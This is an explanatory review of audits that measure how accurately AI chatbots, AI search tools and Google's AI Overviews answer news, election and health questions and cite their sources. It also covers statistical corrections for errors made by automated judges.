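Google set Gemini to block questions about elections. When AlgorithmWatch tested several chatbots before later German state elections, it sent its questions through a programming interface. AlgorithmWatch reported that Google objected to this method because people don't normally use Gemini that way, and said that Gemini had blocked election questions as intended in Google's own tests. Blocking prevents Gemini from giving wrong election dates, but it also prevents voters from getting the correct date from it.

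### Finding the article behind an excerpt

In February 2025 researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism tested whether eight AI search tools could identify news articles from excerpts. They took ten articles from each of 20 publishers, copied an excerpt from each article, and asked every tool for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address.

*AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published in the Columbia Journalism Review, reported that AI search tools answered more than 60% of 1,600 queries incorrectly. The error rate ranged from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3, a chatbot from xAI.

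Most of the tools rarely admitted that they didn't know an answer. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of its 200 excerpts, expressed doubt in only 15 replies and never declined to answer. Copilot was the exception and declined more often than it answered. The paid versions of Perplexity and Grok got more excerpts right than the free versions but also more wrong, mainly because they guessed where the free versions declined.

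Declining to answer would often have been correct. Some publishers had disallowed the tools' crawlers (programs that collect web pages) from their sites, so a tool that followed this rule might have been unable to find the article.

To identify the source of an excerpt, a tool must find the particular article it came from, and a different report of the same event is a wrong answer. If someone asks who won an election, hundreds of pages give the answer and the chatbot needs only one of them. Ordinary search engines do well at identifying excerpts because they can match the exact words. An AI search tool writes its own queries, and it probably often searches for the subject of the excerpt rather than its wording.

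The researchers also used only excerpts for which Google returned the original article in its first three results. The task was therefore possible, but ordinary search was guaranteed to succeed every time. OpenAI's choice of questions had biased SimpleQA in a similar way.

Grok 3's score shows why the 60% should not be read as a rate of false statements. In its 200 replies, 154 citations led to error pages, and it often invented the address even when it had identified the right article. Dead links are a fault, especially for publishers, but they don't measure how often Grok 3 makes false statements about the news. CJR acknowledges that the test may not reflect typical use and that the researchers ran each query only once, so a second run would probably give somewhat different replies.

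### Twenty-two broadcasters grade the same questions

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, organised a larger test with the BBC, and they published the results in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In May and June 2025, journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 questions and collected 2,709 replies in 14 languages. The questions were based on what audiences had searched for, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "Is Trump starting a trade war?"

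The journalists graded each reply on five criteria and marked any problem as minor or significant. The shares with a significant problem were:

- **Sourcing:** 31%, including claims that the cited page didn't support and replies with no links
- **Accuracy:** 20%, including altered or invented quotations
- **Context:** 14%, where a reader who didn't know the subject might be misled
- **Opinion presented as fact:** 6%
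- **Editorialising:** 6% of the replies that used the broadcaster's own material, where the chatbot added a judgement that readers might attribute to the broadcaster

45% of replies had at least one significant problem, and 81% had a problem of some kind. Only 20% had a significant accuracy problem, so more than half of the replies with a significant problem had no significant error of fact or quotation.

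Some of the mistakes were basic. Copilot told a Dutch broadcaster that Francis was the current pope and, in the same reply, that he had died in April. Others were much harder to notice. ChatGPT said that climate change had intensified 25 of 219 extreme weather events in 2024. The figure of 219 came from its source, but scientists had studied only 29 of those events in detail, and climate change had intensified 25 of the 29.

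Gemini did far worse than the other chatbots overall, but about the same on accuracy.

| Chatbot | Any significant problem | Significant sourcing problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

All four chatbots had significant accuracy problems in 18% to 22% of replies. Gemini gave no link to a specific page in 42% of its replies, and often wrote "according to" a broadcaster without linking to anything from it. The test may have encouraged these attributions, because every question began with an instruction to use that broadcaster's sources where possible, which few ordinary users type. Without Gemini, the overall figure would have been about 34%.

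The EBU and BBC acknowledge that the journalists probably didn't all apply the scale in the same way. The share of replies with a significant problem ranged from 26% at one broadcaster to 67% at another. Each graded only about 120 replies, and some of the spread may reflect real differences between languages.

The broadcasters also have a stake in the result. They were judging how chatbots had treated their own work, and EBU (2025) said in its press release that its members were pressing regulators to enforce existing laws on information integrity. The published examples are specific enough to check, so the problems are clearly real. The stake matters more for borderline judgements, such as how much missing context makes a problem "significant".

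The 45% figure also does not cover AI Overviews. The EBU and BBC considered including them but found that Google often didn't show one for these questions.

### Have the answers improved?

The BBC had run a similar test on its own in December 2024. By the BBC's grades alone, the share of replies with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37% in six months. With 362 replies in the first round and 237 in the second, a fall that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. The share with accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%, which could be due to chance.

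The second round used free versions of three chatbots that the BBC had tested in paid versions in the first round, which should have made the results worse. But the broadcasters had to choose the second set of questions further ahead, so it probably included fewer developing stories, which should have made the results better.

The chatbots also declined fewer questions, 0.5% in the second round against 3% in the BBC's first. The EBU and BBC cite a similar finding by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. In its tests, chatbots declined 31% of questions in August 2024 and none a year later, and NewsGuard blamed this change for an increase in false answers. A newer chatbot can therefore have a higher error rate than an older one, even if it can answer more questions correctly.

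A 2026 test by NewsGuard and NPR, the American public radio network, had more encouraging results. Its questions assumed that false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia were true. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the stories and repeated them uncritically less often than search engines did. According to *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026), every chatbot caught the false premise when asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had shelled.

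This result looks much better than Bing Chat's inventions about Swiss politicians, but the test had only 30 questions, and well-known propaganda is an easier case. Journalists have usually debunked it already, so a chatbot can find their articles. When a chatbot invents a scandal, there is no such article to find. The AI summaries above search results, which people see without asking for them, did worse than the chatbots.

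Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asks chatbots about claims it is investigating just before it publishes its own findings. It reported finding 39 major errors in the first five months. Several chatbots, for example, said that an AI-generated picture of a broken aircraft window was real. Some chatbots gave the right answer days later, often citing Full Fact. The error rate can't be calculated without the total number of questions, but the results suggest that chatbots are least reliable in the first hours of a story, when people are most likely to ask about it.

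### Why these figures are so much higher than 9%

| Test | Task | What counted as a failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oumi, 2026 | Answer a short factual question | A wrong answer | 9% |
| AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics, 2023 | Answer a voter's question | Any factual error | 31% |
| EBU and BBC, 2025 | Answer a question about the news | A significant problem on any of five criteria | 45% |
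| CJR, 2025 | Identify the article behind an excerpt | A wrong article, publisher or address | Over 60% |

The broadcasters' stricter grading explains much of the gap between their results and Oumi's. Oumi's 9% does not take sources into account, and the broadcasters' figure falls from 45% to 20% when only accuracy is counted. That 20% still covers everything in a reply, including quotations, while Oumi graded only the answer to the question.

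How often replies have problems also depends on the subject. The EBU and BBC listed the questions that most and least often led to significant problems, not counting problems with sourcing. The figure was 48% for whether Trump was starting a trade war, 47% for how many people had died in the Myanmar earthquake, and 9% for how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The last figure comes from only about 90 replies, so its exact match with Oumi's figure is a coincidence, but it suggests that chatbots do about as well on simple, settled facts in the news as on other simple facts.

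The age of the models probably explains less. The broadcasters tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Oumi's first round, which probably also used a version of Gemini 2.5, found 15% of overviews wrong. But Bing Chat, tested in 2023, was much older than any of these systems, and nobody has put the same election questions to a current system under the same conditions, so its 31% result is now mainly of historical interest.

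### How an old figure outlives the chatbots it measured

Within days, some coverage of the Tow Center's 60% figure left out that it applied to tools citing news. *AI search engines are confidently wrong more than half the time* (Nolan, 2025) included this condition, but TechSpot wrote that AI search engines "are inaccurate 60 percent of the time", which a reader would naturally take to cover any question.

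Some coverage also leaves out when the tests were done. In April 2026, *EBU and BBC study finds AI assistants often misreport news* (Çıtak, 2026) called the study "new research", although the broadcasters had collected the replies about ten months earlier. ChatGPT was running on GPT-4o at the time, and Google had released Gemini 3 since then. The 45% figure was still circulating in July 2026, when the EBU called for tighter rules on AI at a United Nations event in Geneva. *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (Advanced Television, 2026) gave the study's date, so readers could tell that the figure was old.

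Old figures remain in use partly because new ones take a lot of work. Journalists in the EBU test said that checking a single reply could take several hours. The EBU said in 2025 that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but even a faithful repeat would be hard to interpret. The question about the death toll in Myanmar would now be easier because the toll no longer changes from day to day, and a question about a new disaster might be harder or easier than the original. Testers could separate changes in a chatbot from changes in the difficulty of the questions by putting the same new questions to an old and a new version, but only while the company still offers the old one.

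## Audits of whether the cited pages support the answer

Poor sourcing was the most common serious fault in the EBU and BBC's test, affecting 31% of the answers. But the journalists gave each answer a single grade for sourcing, which doesn't show how much of the answer a reader could confirm by clicking the links. To measure that, researchers compare each sentence in an answer with the pages cited for it.

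### Citation recall and citation precision

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) introduced the two standard measures. Citation recall is the share of an answer's statements that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they accompany.

Suppose someone asks a search engine how to get rid of dandelions without chemicals, and it replies with five sentences and six citations to four pages, labelled A to D.

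| Sentence | Cites | What the pages contain | Supported? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dandelions regrow from bits of root left in the soil. | A | The same fact | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| Dig them out in spring, after rain. | A, B | A has "after rain", B has "in spring" | Yes | 2 of 2 |
| Boiling water kills the leaves and the root. | C | Only that it kills the leaves | No | 0 of 1 |
| Vinegar works on young plants. | None | | No | |
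| Tall grass shades out new seedlings. | B, D | B has the same fact, D is an advert for mowers | Yes | 1 of 2 |

Three of the five sentences have full support, so citation recall is 60%. Four of the six citations count, so citation precision is 67%. Pages A and B each support only half of the second sentence, but both count because together they cover all of it. Page C also supports half of a sentence, but it doesn't count because the reader can't confirm the other half.

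An engine could easily do well on one measure and badly on the other. If it kept only the first citation, precision would rise to 100% and recall would fall to 20%. If it cited all four pages after each of the five sentences, recall would not fall, but precision could drop to 20%.

### Four engines in 2023

In February and March 2023, Liu and colleagues put 1,450 queries to each of the search engines Bing Chat, Perplexity, NeevaAI and YouChat. The queries included old Google searches, new questions from Reddit and essay questions from an Oxford entrance exam. Thirty-four paid annotators rated how useful each answer seemed, then opened the cited pages and graded the citations.

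| Engine | Citation recall | Citation precision | Perceived usefulness (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 4.34 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 4.48 |
| Perplexity | 68.7% | 72.7% | 4.56 |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 4.62 |
| Average | 51.5% | 74.5% | 4.50 |

YouChat often gave no citations at all, which pulls down the average recall. The other three average 65%.

One answer in the study repeats the Bard advertisement's mistake about the Webb telescope and cites a NASA page that reports only that Webb had confirmed its first planet. This makes it more likely that Bard's error also came from a careless paraphrase.

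Liu and colleagues found that engines with less precise citations seemed more useful, with a correlation of −0.96 between citation precision and perceived usefulness. They suggest this is because some engines copied closely from their sources. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied passages about biological evolution. Its citations were accurate, but the answer was of little use.

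The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The four pairs of averages in the table give the same correlation of −0.96, so it compares four engines rather than thousands of answers. The engines' usefulness scores also differ by less than 0.3 points. The correlation doesn't show that, within one engine, the more helpful answers have worse citations. All these figures are now out of date, because the engines of early 2023 were much weaker than current ones.

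### 98,020 claims from AI Overviews

The largest audit of AI Overviews is the one by Xu and colleagues, which ran from 13 March to 21 April 2026. It had five steps:

1. Every day, a program collected the queries that Google listed as trending in the United States, in 19 categories.
2. It typed each query into Google in a fresh browser with no search history, 55,393 times in all.
3. When an overview appeared, the program saved its text and the text of the pages it cited.
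4. A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, split each overview into single factual claims, 98,020 of which the researchers could check.
5. The same model compared each claim with the cited pages and gave it one of five labels.

Google showed an overview for 13.7% of the queries. The rate was 64.7% for queries that began with a question word and 9.5% for the rest. It was 84.3% for questions with "how" and 47.9% for those with "who". The rate was 7.5% for politics and 26.6% for health, so Google doesn't limit overviews equally on all sensitive subjects.

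The share of queries that return an AI overview depends heavily on which queries are tested. Xu and colleagues' overall rate was 13.7%, but just over half of their queries were about sports, where the rate was 9.8%. *The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026) reports overviews on 67% of its United States queries in 2025, but about two-thirds of its queries were questions. Applying Xu and colleagues' rates for questions and for other queries to that mix gives 46%, so the mix of queries accounts for roughly three-fifths of the difference between the two studies. Neither 13.7% nor 67% is the rate for all Google searches.

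The claims received these labels:

| Label | Share of claims | Example of a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Clear: a cited page states it | 84.6% | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners* |
| Vague: the pages support it loosely | 4.4% | The 2026 Oscars would end at about 10:30 p.m. |
| Ambiguous: the cited pages disagree | 1.4% | *Good Grief* is a 2024 film (one page gives 2023) |
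| Incorrect: a cited page contradicts it | 2.7% | Artemis II orbits the Moon (a page describes a single loop around it) |
| Omitted: the retrieved text doesn't address it | 7.0% | Tickets for the Coachella festival are on sale at AXS |

Xu and colleagues count claims with any of the last three labels as unsupported, and these make up 11.0% of all claims. The cited pages contradicted the overview or each other for 4.1% of claims, and the retrieved text did not address the point for 7.0%.

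The audit is more lenient than Liu and colleagues' in two ways. First, it counts vague support as support. In one such case, the only page that mentioned a 10:30 finish for the Oscars was about the 2025 ceremony. Counting these claims as unsupported would raise the unsupported share to 15.4%. Second, it compares each claim with every page cited anywhere in the overview, so a link beside the wrong sentence doesn't count as an error. The rise from 51.5% support in 2023 to 89.0% in 2026 therefore overstates the improvement.

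The result also looks worse when counted by overview instead of by claim, since 58.1% of overviews had at least one unsupported claim. This helps explain why Oumi, which failed an answer for a single unsupported claim, reported a figure as high as 56%. Overviews contained about 13 claims on average. If the unsupported claims were scattered at random, only about 22% of overviews would have none. The actual share was 41.9%, so the unsupported claims must be concentrated in certain overviews. In 2.7% of overviews, the cited pages supported fewer than half of the claims.

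### What could make the 11% too high or too low

Two annotators checked both parts of the model's work. In 100 overviews, the model extracted 1,379 claims, of which 24 were faulty, but it missed 273 facts. About one fact in six therefore never reached the second stage, and nobody knows whether the cited pages support those facts more or less often than the rest.

For the second stage, annotators reviewed 20 verdicts for each label and agreed with 98 of the 100. In both disagreements, the model's verdict was too favourable. The annotators confirmed all 60 verdicts of "ambiguous", "incorrect" and "omitted", which suggests that the model rarely flags a claim wrongly. However, they worked from the pages that the model had matched to each claim, and it was instructed to list no pages for an omitted claim, so it isn't clear what they read to confirm that nothing had been missed.

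The annotators also couldn't correct for pages that the program had failed to read. The program skipped Facebook, YouTube, Reddit and other social platforms, which supplied 14.2% of the citations. Of the 9,449 claims labelled incorrect or omitted, 5,658 came from overviews that cited at least one such page. If those pages supported all 5,658 claims, the unsupported rate would fall to 5.3%. That is a very generous assumption, especially for claims that another cited page contradicts.

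Some pages had changed before the program read them. The cited pages supported only 48.2% of claims in the climate category, mainly because people were asking about the weather and the forecasts had since changed. Google may have reported the forecasts correctly when it answered.

A claim that the cited pages don't support isn't necessarily invented. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) compares claims by ChatGPT, Claude and Grok with all the pages their searches returned, including those they didn't cite. The uncited pages supported 14% to 53% of all claims, depending on the chatbot and the setting. For ChatGPT, these claims scored only slightly lower for factuality than claims supported by the cited pages. Readers still can't check them from the links provided, but choosing better links would fix that without requiring a more truthful model.

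Finally, each overview is only one of the answers the system may give to a query. When Xu and colleagues compared overviews for the same query on different days, only 0.24% of the pairs cited exactly the same pages. Sielinski (2026), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility*, found that Perplexity, ChatGPT's search and Gemini also changed their sources between runs, even at ten-minute intervals, when the web had barely changed. A single check of one query is therefore a poor guide to what the next user will see. The variation matters little for an average over 7,583 overviews. Giving each distinct query equal weight changed the supported share by only 0.14 percentage points.

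An unsupported rate of 5% to 15% seems plausible for these trending queries. The rate for all searches could fall outside that range, because trending queries are more recent than most and more often about sports.

### Are the cited sites more credible than the search results?

A claim can match its cited page and still be wrong if the page is unreliable. The two largest studies of AI Overviews disagree about whether the cited sites are more credible than those on the first page of results. Xu and colleagues found that they were, while Aral and colleagues found that they were less credible.

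Xu and colleagues used a scale called PC1, which combines several expert and crowd ratings of news sites into a score from 0 to 1. Reuters scores 1.000, The New York Times 0.859 and Facebook 0.407. The pages that overviews cited averaged 0.732, compared with 0.611 for the first page of results.

Aral and colleagues used ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, which sorts media outlets into high, medium and low credibility. The researchers merged the lower two groups, so a generally decent outlet with some lapses counted the same as a conspiracy site. The ratings covered only about 19% of the sites that overviews cited and 21% of those in the ordinary results, so the comparison leaves out most of the pages. PC1, another set of ratings, covered 60% of the links in overviews and 49% of those in the ordinary results.

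Xu and colleagues suggest that their finer scale gives a better comparison, but this can't be the whole explanation, because overviews still scored higher when the researchers repeated their analysis with factuality ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check. Their other results suggest that social media matters more. Social platforms supplied half of the links on the first page but only 14.2% of the citations in overviews. When the researchers compared only sites that were also covered by another list of ratings, which probably leaves out most social platforms, the gap in PC1 scores shrank from 0.122 to 0.008.

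The position of the links matters too. When Xu and colleagues averaged the scores within each query, the result depended on how far down the page they went:

| First-page links included | Average score of pages cited in overviews | Average score of first-page links |
|---|---|---|
| First link | 0.740 | 0.777 |
| First three | 0.736 | 0.753 |
| First five | 0.734 | 0.740 |
| First ten | 0.730 | 0.696 |
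| All | 0.728 | 0.618 |

The overview's sources are slightly less credible than the top result, which a user might otherwise have opened. They are clearly more credible only when compared with the whole results page, much of which few people read.

The queries also differed. Aral and colleagues took 11,372 queries from existing collections, mostly old Google and Bing searches and Quora questions, and ran them for up to 243 countries in 2024 and 2025. Xu and colleagues used current American trends in 2026, after Google had changed the model behind overviews. Both findings may be right for their own queries, but nobody has run both sets of queries at the same time and applied both sets of ratings to the results.

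Xu and colleagues found that the credibility of the sources was largely unrelated to the share of supported claims, so more credible sources would not necessarily make the summaries more faithful.

### Chatbots and research tools

Audits of other products have reported much higher failure rates. For *Verified Misguidance* (2026), Seo, Jeong and colleagues put 11,200 questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, to ten models from five companies. An automated judge compared 761,495 citations with the pages they linked to and found that 30.6% misrepresented the page, with rates ranging from 12.3% to 44.9% across models. By a separate measure, 27.1% of the citations were to an unsuitable kind of source, such as a personal blog for a medical question.

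Models that chose more suitable sources did not necessarily represent them more accurately. GPT-5 cited an unsuitable source 8.0% of the time but misrepresented 42.3% of its sources. A Claude Haiku model misrepresented 12.3% of its sources but cited an unsuitable one 30.1% of the time.

Seo and colleagues describe their failure rates as lower bounds because their program could not read many forum pages. That makes sense for the rate of unsuitable sources, since forums are often unsuitable. It is less convincing for the rate of misrepresentation, because a model can summarise a forum post accurately.

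*DeepTRACE* (Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested search engines and "deep research" tools, which run many searches and write a long report. More than half of its 303 questions were on contested subjects, such as whether to ban bottled water. With ordinary web search, 58.9% of GPT-5's relevant statements had no support in any source it listed, compared with 12.5% in its deep research mode. The same model can therefore do much better or worse depending on how the company sets up the search.

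Some of DeepTRACE's other figures are hard to believe. It reports that 97.5% of the relevant statements from Perplexity's research mode were unsupported, but that 58% of the mode's citations supported the statements they accompanied. A statement with an accurate citation counts as supported, so both figures can be true only if nearly all the accurate citations were on statements that the judge considered irrelevant. The judge's decisions about support also had a correlation of only 0.62 with those of human annotators.

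### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

An automated judge can miss an unsupported claim or flag a supported one. Its sensitivity is the share of unsupported claims it flags, and its specificity is the share of supported claims it passes.

Suppose an audit covers 1,000 claims, 100 of them unsupported, and the judge has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%. The judge flags 90 of the 100 unsupported claims, but also 90 of the 900 supported ones, so the audit reports that 18% of claims are unsupported when the true rate is 10%.

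The measured rate is made up of correct flags and false alarms:

measured rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving this for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this is (0.18 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.08 / 0.80, or 10%. The formula is called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after the researchers who proposed it in 1978 for imperfect screening tests.

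An LLM judge's errors can make a system's score too high or too low. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a judge that passes 30% of bad answers and rejects 10% of good ones. If 90% of a system's answers are good, this judge would pass 84% of them overall. If only 50% are good, it would pass 60%. The measured gap between the two systems is therefore 24 percentage points instead of 40.

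The correction requires people to label a sample of the claims. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues did this for health answers in *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), and the correction raised the share of supported statements from 47.1% to 56.7%. In 16 of the 19 cases where the judge and the human coders disagreed, the judge had been too strict. The judge was a version of HallOumi. Oumi used a newer version, which may make fewer such mistakes.

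Xu and colleagues' judge erred in the other direction. The annotators rejected one of 20 "clear" verdicts and one of 20 "vague" ones. If both claims were unsupported, and so are 5% of all the claims the judge passed, the true rate of unsupported claims is 15.5% rather than 11.0%. The judge would then have caught only 71% of the unsupported claims, even though it agreed with the annotators on 98 of 100 verdicts. But the "clear" claim may have deserved a "vague" verdict instead, which would leave the rate close to 11%. A check of 20 verdicts is too small to settle this, because one mistake in 20 is compatible with a true error rate between almost zero and about 25%.

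The correction also becomes unreliable when the judge is poor. If sensitivity and specificity are both 55%, the bottom of the fraction is 0.10, so an error of one percentage point in the measured rate becomes an error of ten points in the corrected rate. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, warns that comparisons between systems are even less reliable. A judge may grade one model's answers more accurately than another's, and if researchers apply the same correction to both, they can confidently rank the worse model first, as happened in one of Fiedler's tests. An audit that ranks search engines therefore needs a separate sample of human labels for each engine.

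## Audits of health answers

In September 2026, Agnoli and colleagues at Northwestern University collected AI Overviews for thousands of health questions. They compared the text with the cited pages to see whether the pages supported it, a check that any reader could do. They also graded the text against physicians' criteria, since it takes medical knowledge to tell whether a health answer is right and complete.

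Health is a demanding test because errors can injure people. Someone who wrongly reads that a blood test result is normal may skip the appointment where a doctor would have found the disease. For this reason, Google's "Your Money or Your Life" policy requires extra scrutiny of health content in ordinary search results, as Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) point out in *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*. Google's ranking also favours academic and government sites over commercial ones for medical searches, according to Agnoli and colleagues. AI Overviews select their sources differently, so these protections may not apply to them.

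Menczer (2026), in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information*, argues that when AI guidance harms someone, no record exists outside the platform and independent researchers can't measure the consequences. Audits examine only the answers people might have read, so they can't establish what happened to those people afterwards.

### The Northwestern audit

The questions came from HealthBench, OpenAI's set of 5,000 realistic health conversations. For each conversation, physicians wrote a rubric that assigns points to what a good answer should include and the mistakes it should avoid. One criterion adds 7 points for stating that antibiotics don't treat viral infections. Another deducts 8 for advising a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after a missed one.

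Agnoli and colleagues kept the 3,611 English-language conversations about a health problem and sent them to Google through a service that returns the results page as data. Google produced an overview for 96.4% of them. In the spring, Xu and colleagues had found overviews for only 26.6% of trending health queries, most of which were probably much shorter.

The overviews cited only 44.4% of the pages in the top five ordinary results, although overviews with citations cited 8.5 pages on average. Cleveland Clinic, an American hospital group, supplied 8.0% of the ordinary results but 4.7% of the overviews' citations. Britain's National Health Service supplied 3.1% of the results and 1.5% of the citations. Commercial health sites such as WebMD and Healthline had slightly larger shares in overviews than in ordinary results. The National Institutes of Health, the American government's medical research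 agency, was the largest source in both, with about 12% of each.

The researchers also scored pages for six signs of trustworthiness, such as a visible date or a qualified author. The pages listed in overviews did worse on four of the six, but the largest gap was only 0.59 against 0.64. Some of this gap may be because the overviews listed more than five pages, and longer lists usually include more minor sites.

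For the support check, the researchers divided the overviews into 24,060 statements, each a paragraph or a bullet point. About a fifth were factual statements with no citation, and others were headings or cited a page that the program couldn't read. The cited pages supported an estimated 56.7% of the remaining 12,175 statements, after correction for the judge's errors. The correction relies on 100 hand-checked statements, so the true figure could be anywhere from 45% to 69%. In one example, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child had bumped their head. The overview said to keep the child awake, which none of the cited pages advised.

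The researchers left out 2,618 statements affected by unreadable pages because no readable page supported them. The support rate would be about 64% if the unread pages supported all of these statements, and about 47% if they supported none.

### How the overviews did on the physicians' rubrics

Overviews earned 38.2% of the available points, but this score is not the share of their text that was correct. They scored 54.2% on accuracy and 21.6% on completeness, and 89% of the accuracy points they lost were for missing content rather than false statements. OpenAI designed the rubrics for chatbot replies, which are somewhat longer than overviews, and longer overviews scored slightly higher.

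Of the 2,065 overviews for which the rubric listed at least one inaccurate or potentially harmful claim to avoid, 22.2% contained such a claim. One listed claim was advice to check blood levels every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days.

Physicians presumably named mistakes where they expected them, so 22.2% is probably too high for health questions in general. But these 458 or so overviews are 13% of those graded, and the rest may contain mistakes that nobody named. The count also includes harmless inaccuracies.

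Overviews did best on emergencies. They referred people to care with appropriate urgency in 94.9% of 413 cases. Of the overviews on emergency questions, 13.0% contained a named mistake, compared with 35.4% of those on questions that tested whether answers were detailed enough.

GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, assigned all these scores because the researchers had no clinical training and there were 41,180 criteria to apply. No physician graded the overviews. On 3,000 older chatbot replies, GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians slightly more than the physicians agreed with one another, but that check covered only HealthBench's 34 general criteria, and about 85% of the criteria in the audit each applied to only one conversation.

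GPT-4.1 rated 93.4% of the overviews it checked as free of factual errors, but it also flagged 28% of those for a mistake named in their own rubric. Agnoli and colleagues conclude that the general check misses errors. That is likely, but the rubric checks could also raise false alarms. If a rubric named three mistakes and GPT-4.1 wrongly detected each one 3% of the time, it would flag about 9% of the overviews that contained none of them. A physician could probably settle the question by reading 100 of the flagged overviews.

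### Accuracy was unrelated to support

Agnoli and colleagues found that overviews that stuck more closely to their cited pages were not noticeably more accurate or complete. The correlation between an overview's support rate and its score for accuracy and completeness was only 0.01, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Overviews without citations scored 40.4%, about the same as the 39.2% for those with citations.

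The sample was large enough to rule out a measured correlation much above 0.05. Measurement error could hide a stronger relationship, because the judge could check only about four statements per overview and mistakes by either grader push a correlation towards zero. But even if errors had shrunk the correlation to a third of its true size, the true figure would be at most about 0.15, which is still weak.

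Agnoli and colleagues offer several explanations. Gemini may answer mostly from what it learned in training, or the system may write the answer first and then look for pages that match. Some of the pages may also be out of date. The researchers suggest asking Gemini the same questions with and without search to tell these explanations apart.

The rubrics probably contribute too. Most points were lost for missing content, so an overview could summarise its sources accurately and still score badly for leaving out a symptom for which the patient should see a doctor.

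The result applies to whole overviews, not to individual claims. Readers can still open a link and find that the page contradicts the sentence beside it. But they have little reason to trust one health overview more than another just because its cited pages support its claims better.

### Riskier questions and missing citations

Google attached no citations to 9.4% of the overviews. The share rose from 6.4% on low-risk questions to 17.6% on high-risk ones, so overviews seemed to lack links most often where people most needed to check the answers. The researchers assigned the risk levels themselves, and their high-risk group combined emergencies with the questions that tested for detail.

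Much of the pattern seems to come from the length of the questions. Questions whose overviews had no citations averaged 74 words, while the others averaged 41. About 40% of the questions combined several user messages from a conversation into one Google search, which few people would type. Among single messages of up to 44 words, the share of overviews without citations was 4.3% for low-risk questions and 7.5% for high-risk ones.

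The collection method may also have contributed. Xu and colleagues, who used an ordinary browser, found at least one citation in every overview they collected.

Question length does not explain the other results. On the shorter questions, the support rate before correction was 49.9% instead of 47.1%, and the score for accuracy and completeness barely changed. But even these questions are longer than most Google searches, so the audit doesn't measure how well overviews answer a search like "baby fever".

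### Why 57% here and 89% on trending queries

Xu and colleagues found support for 89.0% of claims in overviews on trending queries. Subject matter can't explain the gap, because health had the highest support rate of their 19 categories, at 94.8%, though this was based on only 74 overviews. The methods differed in several ways.

| | Agnoli and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Health questions, half of them over 31 words | Trending searches, mostly five words or fewer |
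| What the judge checked | Whole sentences | Single factual claims |
| Pages it could use | Only those cited for that paragraph or bullet | Every page cited in the overview |
| Judge's known bias | Too strict, then corrected | Slightly too lenient |

Checking whole sentences rather than individual claims gives a much lower rate of support. If each of a sentence's three claims independently has an 89% chance of being supported, all three are supported only 70% of the time. The real drop would be smaller because unsupported claims tend to occur together. Agnoli and colleagues were more lenient in another respect, because they passed a paragraph if at least half of its factual sentences passed.

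Their judge also checked long pages one section at a time, and a single section had to support the whole sentence. If one page listed drowsiness as an effect of a drug and another listed nausea, a sentence mentioning both would fail, even with links to both pages. The hand check should have caught some of these cases, but it was small.

Harder questions probably explain less of the difference. Before correction, support fell only from 52.2% on the simplest questions to 46.3% on the most complex. Nobody has applied both methods to the same overviews, so the size of each effect is unknown. The 57% figure is more relevant to someone who clicks the link beside a piece of health advice hoping to find that advice on the page.

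### Baby care and pregnancy

Hu and colleagues ran an earlier audit in April 2025, with 1,508 questions about baby care and pregnancy. Most were real Bing searches, and the rest were versions of such searches that asked whether something was "safe" or "unsafe". Google showed an overview for 84% of the 1,508 questions.

The audit's best-known figure is an inconsistency rate of 33%, which later papers have not always described correctly. Xu and colleagues cite the audit for inconsistencies between overviews and their cited sources, but Hu and colleagues did not make that comparison. They compared overviews with featured snippets on the 322 results pages that showed both. The two disagreed in 32.3% of cases:

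- **Numbers that didn't match:** 18.7%, such as whether baby acne clears up within "weeks or months" or within "a few days to a couple of weeks"
- **Other mismatches:** 11.8%, such as different conditions or levels of risk
- **Direct contradictions:** 1.8%, or about six pages

This is not an error rate, because nobody checked whether the overview or the snippet was right. In one contradiction, the overview said that feta cheese could be unsafe in pregnancy, while the snippet listed it among safe foods. Feta made from unpasteurised milk can carry listeria, which can cause a miscarriage, so both answers could be defended for different cheeses, but a pregnant woman reading the page would still not know whether to eat hers.

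Only 11% of overviews advised seeing a health professional. Hu and colleagues call this a critical lack but acknowledge that there is no agreed standard for which questions need such advice. Some questions, like how long baby acne lasts, may not need it, which is probably why the figure is so far below the 94.9% for emergencies in the Northwestern audit.

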